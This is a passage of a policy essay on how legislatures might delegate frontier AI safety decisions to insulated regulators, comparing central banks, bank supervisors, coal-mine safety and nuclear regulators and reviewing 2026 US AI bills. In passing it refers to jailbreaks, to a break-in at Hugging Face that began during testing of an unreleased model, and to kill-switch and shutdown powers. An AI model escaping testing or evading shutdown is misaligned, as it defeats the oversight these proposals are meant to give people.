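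Nagel thinks the effect often shrinks once researchers deal with these problems but remains significant in most of the careful studies. He runs a central bank, and Jung works for one, so both have a stake in the answer. Still, the research probably supports the modest claim that legal independence helps somewhat in countries whose politics already support it.

Independence doesn't prevent mistakes. The Federal Reserve adopted a policy framework in 2020 that no president had forced on it. Donald Kohn, who worked closely with three Fed chairs, thinks the framework contributed to the Fed's late response to inflation in 2021 (Kohn (2026)).

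Politicians who lose control of one policy may also use another to get the result they want. Aklin and Kern found that governments tended to weaken financial regulation after making their central banks more independent, which let them expand credit by other means. Similarly, legislators who couldn't get an insulated AI agency to approve a model might instead shield its developer from lawsuits, so a strict release standard wouldn't necessarily lead to more precaution overall.

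### Bank supervisors

Bank supervision is closer to AI safety regulation than setting interest rates is, because supervisors make decisions about particular firms. Legislatures have also been less willing to give up control of supervision than of interest rates. Kohn says the Federal Reserve's independence doesn't extend to regulation, "which is more inherently political."

In *Does Regulatory and Supervisory Independence Affect Financial Stability?*, Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020) studied reforms that gave supervisors more independence, using data on more than 3,000 banks from 1999 to 2019. Their index of independence covers how the head of the agency is appointed and removed, and whether the government must approve the agency's rules and budget. After a reform, the share of a bank's loans that borrowers had stopped repaying properly was about 2.8 percentage points lower. Banks'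 profits didn't suffer, but they lent less, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that independent supervisors are stricter.

That is some of the best evidence that insulation makes a regulator tougher, but many of the reforms came in 2011 and 2012, probably in response to the financial crisis. Bad loans were high then and would have fallen in many countries without reform. The statistical model controls for trends common to all countries, but not for a country that reformed because its own banks were in unusual trouble.

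A later version of the study extended the index to 98 countries. Sowerbutts (2025) reports in *Regulatory independence and financial stability* that a one-unit rise in the index was associated with 0.4 percentage points fewer bad loans. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 2.8, which was the average effect of reforms of any size. A World Bank summary adds that the benefit held for large and small banks and for state-owned and private ones, but that independence could backfire where supervisors were very powerful, possibly because banks then had more reason to capture them. The benefit was also less certain during crises. The researchers couldn't test whether independence prevents systemic crises because such crises are too rare. Sowerbutts leaves the question of whether independent supervisors make different decisions to future work.

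As with other such indices, a supervisor's score for legal independence may not match its independence in practice. Germany's supervisor scores low because the finance ministry oversees it and approves its accounts, yet the International Monetary Fund found no sign that the ministry influenced its decisions. Turkey's supervisor scores high, but the Fund was concerned about several channels of political influence.

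*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) isolates the regulator's effect much better. Since the 1990s, US law has made federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. The bank can't choose which supervisor examines it, and its condition doesn't affect the timetable. Both supervisors apply the same rules and give the same kind of rating. Any consistent difference between their ratings must therefore come from the supervisors.

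Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly undid this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgment. States whose supervisors were especially lenient later had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay government aid after the 2008 crisis.

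State supervisors were most lenient where local unemployment was high, which suggests that they feared hurting the local economy. Part of the leniency was also because they had less money and expertise than the federal agencies. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of getting banking jobs. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that state regulators disputed some of the data and complained that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system. Those ties are a fair reason to be wary of the researchers' motives, but they don't explain away the difference between state and federal ratings of the same bank.

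This study separates cause from selection better than the others here, but it tests the combined effect of resources and distance from local interests, not the effect of legal protection from politicians. Most of the leading AI developers are American companies, so an American AI agency would resemble the state supervisors in an important way. Its own country would bear the economic cost of a refusal, while much of the harm prevented might be abroad.

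The two bank studies also report different effects on bad loans. Fraccaroli and his co-authors found fewer bad loans after supervisors became more independent, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found that banks reported more under the tougher federal supervisors. Both can be right, since a strict supervisor may first make banks admit to bad loans and later stop them from making new ones. Reported incidents could likewise rise at first under a strict AI agency, and legislators who judged the agency by that count would conclude that it was failing.

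### Coal mines in China

Accidents are a better measure of safety than ratings. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2011) uses data from 1995 to 2005 to compare death rates in Chinese coal mines before, during and after a period of decentralization. The period began in March 1998, when the central government handed management of key state mines to the provinces, and ended in February 2001, when it took back safety supervision under a new national body.

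Mine death rates rose sharply under provincial control. Jia and Nie argue that local officials let mines use dangerous but profitable methods in return for bribes or shares. To test this, they looked up the backgrounds of all 71 provincial officials in charge of safety. During the years of local control, death rates were about twice as high where the official was a native of the province and so presumably had closer ties to mine managers. Provinces with more newspapers per person had fewer deaths.

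Other changes across China in those three years could also have raised the national death rate. The comparison between native and outside officials is more convincing because national changes affected both groups. Jia and Nie checked whether Beijing had sent natives to provinces that were already dangerous and found no sign of it. But they describe only a correlation between local control and deaths in the 2017 published version of their paper. The 2001 reform also moved supervision from one level of government to another rather than creating an independent agency, though this seems to have put supervisors far enough from the mine managers to make a difference.

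### Whether a safety-only regulator becomes too strict

Researchers have seldom compared insulated nuclear regulators with politically directed ones, and there may be too few cases to do so. The conference abstract *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority* cites earlier research finding that nuclear safety agencies tend to be less independent and less powerful than regulators in other sectors.

Devanney, in *Conflict of interest yes please*, argues that it was good for nuclear regulators to lack full independence. France built most of its reactors before it created a fully independent safety authority in 2006. Japan built about 60 reactors, in under four years each on average, while its regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for energy supply. But both governments badly wanted reactors, which could explain both the fast construction and the weak regulators. The Fukushima accident of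 2011 also happened under the Japanese arrangement that Devanney admires.

Americans have a similar argument over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its critics blame slow and cautious licensing for the high cost of new reactors. Reactor costs also depend on interest rates, the builders' skills and whether the design changes during construction, so high costs alone don't show that the regulator was too strict. The changes the White House has ordered since 2025 might eventually allow a before-and-after comparison of the agency, but reactors take years to build and serious accidents are rare.

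The fullest official argument that safety regulators are overcautious comes from Britain. In November 2025 a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported to the prime minister that Britain had become the most expensive country in the world for nuclear projects. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, blames this partly on regulators who demand expensive measures for tiny reductions in risk. The diagnosis begins with incentives, on the grounds that "the system punishes failure but cannot reward success." British law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable," and the taskforce finds that both regulators and companies interpret this too strictly.

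Fingleton blames ministers and companies as well as regulators. He says ministers are indecisive, and companies face so little competition that they have no strong reason to keep costs down or dispute an excessive demand. One company told the taskforce that it had rejected a cheaper modular manufacturing method partly because it expected the regulator to dislike it. The regulator said nobody had asked. A regulator can therefore cause too much caution without refusing anything, and counting its refusals would not reveal this.

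The main regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), had already answered the taskforce's interim findings in September. Its *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025) defends independent assessment as the basis of confidence in nuclear safety. It also discloses that in 2023 ONR commissioned an outside review of its culture, which found a "tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion." ONR agreed that companies seldom challenge its decisions. It defended a limit on population density near reactor sites, which the taskforce wanted to loosen, on the grounds that the limit excludes unsuitable places early and saves everyone the cost of assessing them.

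After the final report, ONR (2025) said it was ready to remove unnecessary burdens while keeping rigorous safety standards. The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, and ONR (2026) welcomed its detailed response the following March. ONR's chief inspector told S&P Global that regulators urgently needed to offer more certainty. An agency whose government has just endorsed a critical report would probably say such things whether or not it agreed. Stop Sizewell C, a campaign group that opposes a planned power station, was freer to object. Its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) argued that ONR was already generally proportionate and that politicians were using misleading rhetoric to undermine legal safeguards.

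Some overcaution seems likely given the findings of ONR's own culture review, but its extent is unknown. To protect people who had spoken openly, the taskforce didn't cite the consultation responses and evidence behind its case studies, so outsiders can't check them. It also took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. Its findings don't show that independence caused the overcaution. The taskforce saw the problem most clearly in the defense sector, where one of the safety regulators is part of the Ministry of Defence. Officials who work under a minister can also be cautious for fear of blame.

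The taskforce's main remedy for excessive caution is to have government, instead of regulators, define how much risk the country is prepared to tolerate. Regulators would then apply that definition, much as the Bank of England already works to an inflation target set by government.

Good comparisons of politically insulated and politically directed agencies are hard to find in drug, food and environmental regulation. The best-known change in drug review, the introduction of company fees, altered the agency's funding and deadlines but not its protection from politicians, so it can't show what difference that protection makes.

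### How frontier AI compares

Central banks have had several advantages that make it easier to judge delegation and correct mistakes. No study has tested which of these advantages matter most, so the following comparison rests on judgment.

| Condition | Central bank | Bank supervisor | Nuclear regulator | Frontier AI agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
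| Frequent feedback | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Reversible errors | Mostly | Mostly | Refusals only | Refusals, and some approvals |
| Stable science | Fairly | Fairly | Yes, for older designs | No |
| Many regulated firms | Doesn't apply | Yes | No | No |

An AI agency would have no numerical target like inflation, as Bailey's comparison with financial stability suggested. Fraccaroli and his co-authors think the lack of a measurable goal is one reason governments have been slower to give independence to bank supervisors than to central banks. Legislators have good reason to keep control of an agency if they can't tell whether it is succeeding.

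An agency would get plenty of feedback on small failures, because researchers constantly find new jailbreaks and incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in show where safeguards are weak. But it could handle hundreds of these well and still learn little about its ability to prevent a catastrophe. Feedback on the agency's design would be slower still. In Jung and colleagues' study, the full benefit of central bank reform took about ten years to appear, which is a very long time in AI.

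An agency can usually correct a wrongful refusal easily, although the delay hurts the developer and its customers. Anthropic restored Fable 5 less than three weeks after the June directive. An agency can also reverse a wrongful approval, unless the model has already caused serious harm or the developer has published its weights. An agency therefore has reason to be stricter about open-weight releases than about hosted releases of equally capable models.

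Central bankers have had to change their theories as well. Kohn describes how Paul Volcker, as chair of the Federal Reserve, began to guide policy by the money supply in 1979 and had moved away from it by 1982, when its link to inflation had weakened. But Volcker was still trying to control inflation, whereas an AI agency might find that new models had abilities its tests didn't cover. Its statute would have to let it replace its methods quickly, but that would also make it harder for a court or legislature to hold it to a fixed standard.

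Patterns in an AI agency's decisions would be hard to detect because there are so few frontier developers. Agarwal and colleagues could identify lenient supervisors because they had ratings of many banks. An AI agency might make a few dozen major decisions a year about a handful of companies, and they would differ enough that the agency could defend each as a special case. But these companies are unlikely to accept unreasonable demands as quietly as Britain's nuclear operators do. They compete fiercely and lose customers when they are delayed, and Anthropic publicly disputed the June directive almost at once. An AI agency would therefore hear far more often that it was too strict than that it was too lenient.

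## The terms of a delegation

How far an agency can give in to complaints from developers depends on the law that created it. That law has to specify which decisions the agency makes, how much discretion it has, what conditions allow it to act, who has to prove what, what happens when it misses a deadline, and when its powers expire. A bad choice on one of these terms can undo good choices on the others.

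### Which decisions to hand over

In their 1999 book *Delegating Powers*, the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran compared delegation to a manufacturer's choice between making a part and buying it. Congress can make policy itself by writing the details in committee, which takes expertise and encourages members to trade favors. Or it can delegate to an agency and accept that the result won't be quite what it wanted. They coded more than 250 major laws passed between 1947 and 1992 and found that Congress had largely kept control of tax policy and delegated far more on defense.

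Some members of Congress would keep the biggest decisions about AI for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and again every ten years. A new federal authority would charter only the smaller companies. Members would then vote on individual companies that lobby them, which delegation is supposed to avoid.

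Under a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, Congress itself would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Even with a ban, someone would have to judge whether a particular model was too powerful for humans to control, which is how Casar describes the target. That judgment is at least as hard as any a licensing agency would make, and prosecutors and judges would have to make it if the statute didn't assign it to an agency.

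The legislature also has to choose at what stage the body steps in. A body that only approved releases would have had no authority over the model involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released it.

### How much room to leave

In his 1977 doctoral thesis and a 1984 paper, the economist Bengt Holmström worked out how much freedom a principal should give an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. In his model, the principal can't pay for good decisions and can only limit the agent to a range of decisions, the discretion window.

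Take a scale of precaution from 0 (none) to 10 (no release). Suppose the right level for a new model, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The agency can find out θ and legislators can't. The agency always wants b points more precaution than legislators would, and the legislators' loss is the squared distance between the agency's choice and θ. If they cap the agency at c, it picks θ + b whenever that is below the cap, and c otherwise. The average loss is

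L(c) = [b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (10 − c)³/3] / 10

which is smallest when c = 10 − b.

With b = 2, the best cap is 8 and the average loss is about 2.9. The loss would be about 3.5 if the agency could use the whole scale, and 8.3 if legislators fixed one level, 5, for every model. So a somewhat biased expert is much better than no expert, and the cap adds a modest improvement. With b = 4, the best cap falls to 6, and an agency free to use the whole scale would do worse than a fixed level. At b = 5, the window no longer reduces the loss, and legislators should set the level themselves.

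The legislature needs to limit the agency's range of choices at only one end. An overly strict agency needs a limit on how strict it can be. In this example, it could demand heavy precautions but would have to go back to the legislature to forbid a release. A lenient agency, perhaps one that had grown close to the developers, can keep the power to refuse a release but needs a minimum standard to enforce. The legislature therefore has to guess whether its agency will be too strict or too lenient before it writes the law.

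In Holmström's analysis, legislators have sound aims and lack only information. But if legislators delegate to solve the commitment problem, because they don't trust themselves with a finished model, then taking back the power to refuse it exposes them again to the temptation to approve it.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The official in charge may raise that threshold by regulation but may not lower it, so the agency can only narrow its own coverage. This addresses Dean Ball's fear that an office would extend its reach by moving the threshold. But the rule fits the technology badly. The official must take account of advances in efficiency, and those advances are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers build equally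 dangerous models with less computing. Parshall (2026), in *Congress moves at tech pace*, wants to reverse the rule so that the threshold can go down instead of up. A range with both ends fixed in the statute would address both concerns better than letting the threshold move in only one direction.

Since the Supreme Court's 2024 Loper Bright decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but they still respect discretion that Congress has granted. If Congress wants a safety agency to have room for judgment, it should therefore grant that discretion explicitly in the statute.

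### Picking a like-minded delegate

The window widens as b shrinks, so legislators should give more freedom to delegates who share their aims. Political scientists call the preference for such delegates the ally principle. In 2004, Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz examined how much the principle depends on the usual assumptions and found that it holds in many settings but not all.

The principle of delegating to the most like-minded candidate can fail when that candidate knows less. Suppose legislators' loss is the square of the gap between the level chosen and the right one. An official who wants exactly what they want but typically misjudges the right level by 3 points causes a loss of 9, while one who judges perfectly but always wants 2 points too much causes a loss of at most 4. For frontier AI, where few people can tell whether a safeguard works, a legislature might reasonably accept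 considerable bias in exchange for skill. The principle also fails when the aim is to make a promise believable, as in Rogoff's case for a strict central banker.

The laws Epstein and O'Halloran studied fit the ally principle fairly well. Congress gave the executive branch less discretion when the president came from the other party. From January 2027 Democrats will control both houses while Donald Trump remains president, so if that pattern holds, a new AI law would be detailed and leave officials little discretion.

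Congress can do little to choose an ally, because it doesn't appoint the officials. Under FRONTIER's July text, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the main one, an Under Secretary for AI Security, with no fixed term and no Senate vote, as Parshall points out. Congress would therefore have to rely on the limits and procedure it sets for the delegation.

### Triggers and the burden of proof

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that procedure is a means of political control. Legislators can't watch every decision, and punishing an agency afterwards is slow and often too late. So they require the agency to announce its plans, take comments and give reasons. These steps warn affected groups, who complain to Congress before the decision is final. Procedure can also tilt the outcome towards the groups legislators favor, for example by deciding who has to prove what.

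US law assigns the burden of proof differently for drugs and industrial chemicals. A drug company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the chemicals law of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical already on the market posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the agency banned most products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. Congress loosened those requirements in 2016.

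How much proof to demand depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a wrongful approval does nine times as much damage as a wrongful refusal. The agency should then refuse any model with more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. But if the statute requires the agency to show that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it must approve models whose chance of being dangerous is between 10 and 50 percent. The ratio of nine is invented, and people who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about that number, but the example shows why the ordinary civil standard of proof is a poor default for catastrophic harm.

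Whoever bears the burden also has to produce the evidence. If that is the government, a developer can win by saying nothing.

FRONTIER's July text puts the burden of proof on the government when it uses the bill's strongest power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. Putting the burden on the government makes sense when officials want to switch off a product people already use. It is harder to justify in this bill because, as Parshall notes, the bill gives officials no subpoena power to gather the proof.

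The word "imminent" also narrows the power a good deal. A developer might be about to publish the weights of a model that criminals could turn into a weapon after a year's work. The last chance to prevent that harm would be before publication, a year before it occurred. A court might or might not read "imminent" to cover that case. Congress could remove the doubt by letting officials act when waiting would make the harm impossible to prevent.

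Outside emergencies, licensed verifiers would instead assess the largest developers under the July text by whether their precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The unprotected model from the earlier example would pass, since its benefit of 10 exceeds its expected harm of 6. Verifiers would therefore repeat the calculation that tempts legislators to approve finished models. They would avoid this problem if they tested whether the developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

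A trigger can also fail to cover the event that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the break-in began in a test, with an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing.

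McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's warning system works best for groups that know a decision affects them. A developer always knows when an agency has refused its model, and will quickly complain to its senators. People endangered by a lenient approval usually don't know about it, especially if the test results are secret. Normal procedure therefore makes an AI agency more cautious about refusing than about approving. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons for approvals too, and sending the evidence to officials outside Washington, would help. FRONTIER's July text would let state attorneys general sign up to receive some of the reports.

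### Missed deadlines

A deadline means little unless the law specifies what happens when the agency misses it. Under US merger law, large companies must give notice of a deal, and they can usually complete it if the government does nothing for 30 days. But a company can't sell a new drug without an approval, so the drug stays off the market if the agency doesn't act.

If the agency's failure to respond by the deadline counts as approval, a developer gains by flooding it with documents shortly beforehand, and politicians can weaken the standard by cutting staff. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal means that understaffing creates a moratorium nobody voted for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that how strongly a review requirement binds depends on the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. It adds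 that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than private ones.

Deadlines can also affect the quality of decisions. Since 1992 the US drug regulator has had target dates for its reviews. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before those dates went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The regulator disputed some of their data. If the finding is right, officials who are short of time tend to approve and leave the remaining questions for later, even when the law doesn't count silence as approval.

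A legislature can also choose an outcome between approval and refusal. If the agency misses its deadline, the law could let the developer release the model to a limited group of customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, while the review continues. The developer would get some revenue, and the agency would still have a reason to finish. Limited release works only for models that stay on the developer's servers.

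The law should also set a default for what happens if the agency misses its deadline for writing the rules. FRONTIER's July text gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue the main regulations and prevents states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. AVERI, an institute that supports mandatory audits, asked the sponsors to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to comments collected in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Without such a clause, a slow federal office would leave developers with fewer duties than they had before Congress acted.

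### When the grant expires

An expiry date forces the legislature to reconsider the agency, which is attractive when the science changes as fast as it does in AI. It also means that the agency will end if gridlock prevents the legislature from renewing it, whereas a permanent agency would continue.

Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security temporary powers over security at high-risk chemical plants and renewed them several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew them again, but a single senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The powers lapsed, although almost no one in Congress had chosen to end the inspections.

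Expiry can also weaken the incentive to take precautions, because a developer that starts training now may finish after the agency's powers have expired. Suppose a release earns the developer 10, precautions cost 2, and the developer earns nothing if the agency refuses the model for lacking them. If r is the chance that Congress renews the agency's powers, skipping the precautions earns 10(1 − r) on average and taking them earns 8. The developer skips them only if r is below 20 percent. If the precautions cost 6, it skips them whenever r is below 60 percent. An expiry date therefore has little effect on the incentive to take cheap precautions but seriously weakens the incentive to take expensive ones. Congress could avoid most of the problem by renewing the powers a couple of years before they expire.

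Short limits make more sense for individual orders. Under FRONTIER's July text, an emergency order would last 45 days provisionally and 90 days once final. The secretary could renew it only on a new finding and would have to lift it once the risk had passed. An official would therefore have to defend a hasty order within weeks, but could still keep the model off the market if the order was justified.

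### Closing military bases

Congress once delegated a very unpopular task, closing military bases, and stuck to the result. In the 1980s the Pentagon had more bases than it needed, but each base supported jobs in a member's district. A 1977 law had made large closures so slow that no major base closed for over a decade.

Laws passed in 1988 and 1990 gave the job of recommending military base closures to a temporary commission. Under the 1990 version, the Pentagon first published its criteria and a plan for the size of its forces, then proposed a list of closures. The commission held hearings and could change the list only where the Pentagon had departed substantially from the plan or the criteria. The president could send the list back once, but had to accept or reject it as a whole. If the president sent nothing to Congress by the deadline, that round of closures ended. If the president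 approved the list, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days.

Suppose there are 100 districts and the list has 20 bases. Each closure saves taxpayers 5, spread evenly, and costs the home district 3. Closing all 20 saves each district 1, so 80 districts gain and 20 lose. If members could vote on each base separately, sparing a colleague's base would cost each of the others only 0.05, and the colleague could return the favor on something else. The all-or-nothing vote prevents these trades, which could otherwise remove every base from the list.

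The first four rounds, from 1988 to 1995, closed 97 major bases, and Congress never rejected a list. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking the last list. When opponents of closing the Philadelphia shipyard sued, the Supreme Court held in 1994 that judges could not review the president's decision to accept the list.

The commission bound Congress within each round but could not make it authorize another. After President Bill Clinton tried to protect jobs at two large bases on the 1995 list by giving the work to contractors, Congress did not authorize a new round until 2001. In the 2010s, it repeatedly rejected the Pentagon's requests for more rounds.

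Only part of this carries over to AI. The commission had a task it could finish, published criteria and a fairly clear measure of success. An AI agency would decide on one company's model at a time, so it would have no decisions to bundle. But Congress could use the method for the safety standard. An expert body could propose a complete set of thresholds each year, which would take effect unless Congress rejected the whole set. No member of Congress could then remove just the threshold that troubled a local developer. Decisions on individual models would still need some other protection.

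### What an override should cost

A separate question is whether legislators should be able to set aside a particular decision. In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model of central banking, a government appoints a strict central banker but can override the banker's decisions if it accepts a penalty. The best penalty is above zero, because otherwise the banker would be powerless, but low enough that the government can still respond to an extreme shock.

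The same idea works for the body that counts harm double. Suppose legislators lose 5 by overriding it, through delay, embarrassment or lost votes. When the body refuses the ordinary unprotected model, overriding would gain them 10 − 6 = 4, which is less than 5, so they let the refusal stand and developers keep taking precautions. Now suppose a model is worth 20, with an expected harm of 12 and no available precaution. The body computes 20 − 24 = −4 and refuses. Legislators override the refusal because they would gain 20 − 12 = 8, which is more than 5. Any loss between 4 and 8 would give the same two results.

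But legislators would make the same calculation if the developer had skipped an available precaution. If spending 2 would have removed all the harm, society gets 8 from that model when it could have had 18. The more valuable the model, the more its developer can count on an override, and the less reason the developer has to take precautions. The legislature could allow overrides only after finding that no adequate precaution existed, but it would often have to take the developer's word for that.

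Lobbying has a similar effect. If a promised data center makes the ordinary model look 3 points better to legislators, they gain 7 points by overriding the refusal, so they override it.

In Lohmann's model, the government never overrides the central banker, because the banker sees when an override is coming and gives way just enough to prevent it. An agency that politicians have never overruled may therefore have their respect, or it may be adjusting its decisions to what they want.

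American law makes recent regulations much easier to override than other agency actions. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an agency's action by its own vote and must instead pass a law, which the president can veto. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can strike down a recent regulation by simple majorities, without a Senate filibuster, if the president signs. Congress used the act once before 2017 and then 16 times in two years. A new AI safety standard would be vulnerable to it whenever one party held Congress and the White House.

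Since Trump v. Slaughter, overriding a safety agency has been much easier for the president than for Congress. If the burden of overriding is only 1 for the White House in the example, even the ordinary refusal is overridden.

Since 1967, Canada's finance minister has been able to direct the central bank on monetary policy, but only by a specific written order that the government must publish. No minister has issued one. A similar rule for AI would require a signed and published order for each model on which the government overrides the agency. This would give a president a lawful way to disagree and make firing the director look worse by comparison, though a determined president could still do so.

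### The proposals of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills that were in Washington by early December. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although FRONTIER's July text would have.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before developers release advanced models. Hashim and his co-authors think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or outside use. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The act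 would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes civil penalties, emergency authority and due process.

Anthropic has made two proposals. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes much further. Common Dreams reports that the outline would let the government block models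 that fail independent safety tests, and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can sue developers that break their reporting duties. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The legislature decides whether to make the changes, so this is hardly a delegation. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Ziosi and co-authors (2026) expect California's choices to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

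| Proposal | Who decides | Ground for stopping a model | Court review | Insulation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Expedited hearing, with the burden on the government | None for the Under Secretary | Introduced in July; Trahan has revised it |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No approval | Default rules | Inside a cabinet department | Introduced December 3 |
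| SAFE AI Act | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Default rules, with due process promised | Inside a cabinet department | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's November outline | Federal government, after independent tests | Unsafe test results | Default rules | Independent testers only | Blog post |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Congress | Superintelligence | Default rules | Only a new law could lift the ban | Not enacted |
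| California's SB 53 | Developers | None | The attorney general has to sue | An elected attorney general | In force |

The default rules in the table come from the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies unless a statute replaces it. A company can ask a federal court to set aside a final agency decision that is arbitrary or goes beyond the agency's powers, so a developer can challenge a decision to block its model. People who think the government should have blocked a model have little recourse, because since 1985 the Supreme Court has presumed that judges can't review an agency's decision not to enforce.

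None of these proposals would create an independent agency. FRONTIER and the SAFE AI Act would both give emergency powers to the Commerce Secretary, the official who signed the June letter against Anthropic's models, but would restrain the secretary through procedure. Had FRONTIER been law in June, it would have required a written finding and a hearing at which the government had to prove its case. It would also prevent any federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of catastrophic risk except through its emergency section. But Howard Lutnick's stated reason for the letter was that foreign military intelligence might get the models. A future secretary could give the same reason and perhaps keep using export controls instead.

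Such procedures are better at restraining a secretary who wants to act too much than at prompting one who doesn't want to act at all. FRONTIER's July text doesn't require the secretary to respond to a warning. The SAFE AI Act would grant much wider powers, but it too would give them to officials who answer to a president who has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry," according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Holmström's model gives wide discretion to a delegate whose aims are close to the legislature's, and this delegate's aims may not be. MONITOR handles a passive secretary better, since a model without approval stays off the market, but a secretary who wanted to please developers could still approve everything.

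The bills' political prospects are mixed. Trahan published a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, but Obernolte, her Republican partner in July, has not formally joined it. Schiff's office announced MONITOR on December 3. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override a Trump veto, supporters would still need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Lau and colleagues also report that some incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special AI panel that would take over part of their jurisdiction.

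The SAFE AI Act would give the secretary emergency powers almost immediately but delay most of its other measures for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the evaluators and standards would arrive in September 2028, four months before the next president takes office.

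## Who answers for the decisions

The main bills in Congress would give the power to stop a model to officials who answer to the president. Many people think it belongs there because they consider it undemocratic to give such power to anyone voters can't remove, even indirectly.

### The democratic objection

The objection has three steps:

1. How much risk a society should accept is a value judgment.
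2. In a democracy, value judgments belong to elected representatives.
3. An insulated body should therefore not decide how much risk to accept from AI.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would have representative government decide how society manages frontier AI risks. The Institute for Security and Technology replies in its annotations to the blueprint that politicians would not meet that standard if they merely ratified companies' proposals.

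Deciding how much risk is acceptable clearly requires a value judgment. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) retells an example from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for one day each. Many people would still consider the first case worse, and no measurement can show whether they are right. Starr concluded that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with estimating the risk.

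Some value judgments look technical, such as the choice of a baseline for measuring risk. Whoever chooses the baseline is partly choosing how much risk to accept. Developers often ask how much risk a new model adds to a baseline such as the models already on sale. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise without anyone noticing. If each model is allowed to be 5 percent riskier than the last, the risk can more than double after 15 releases.

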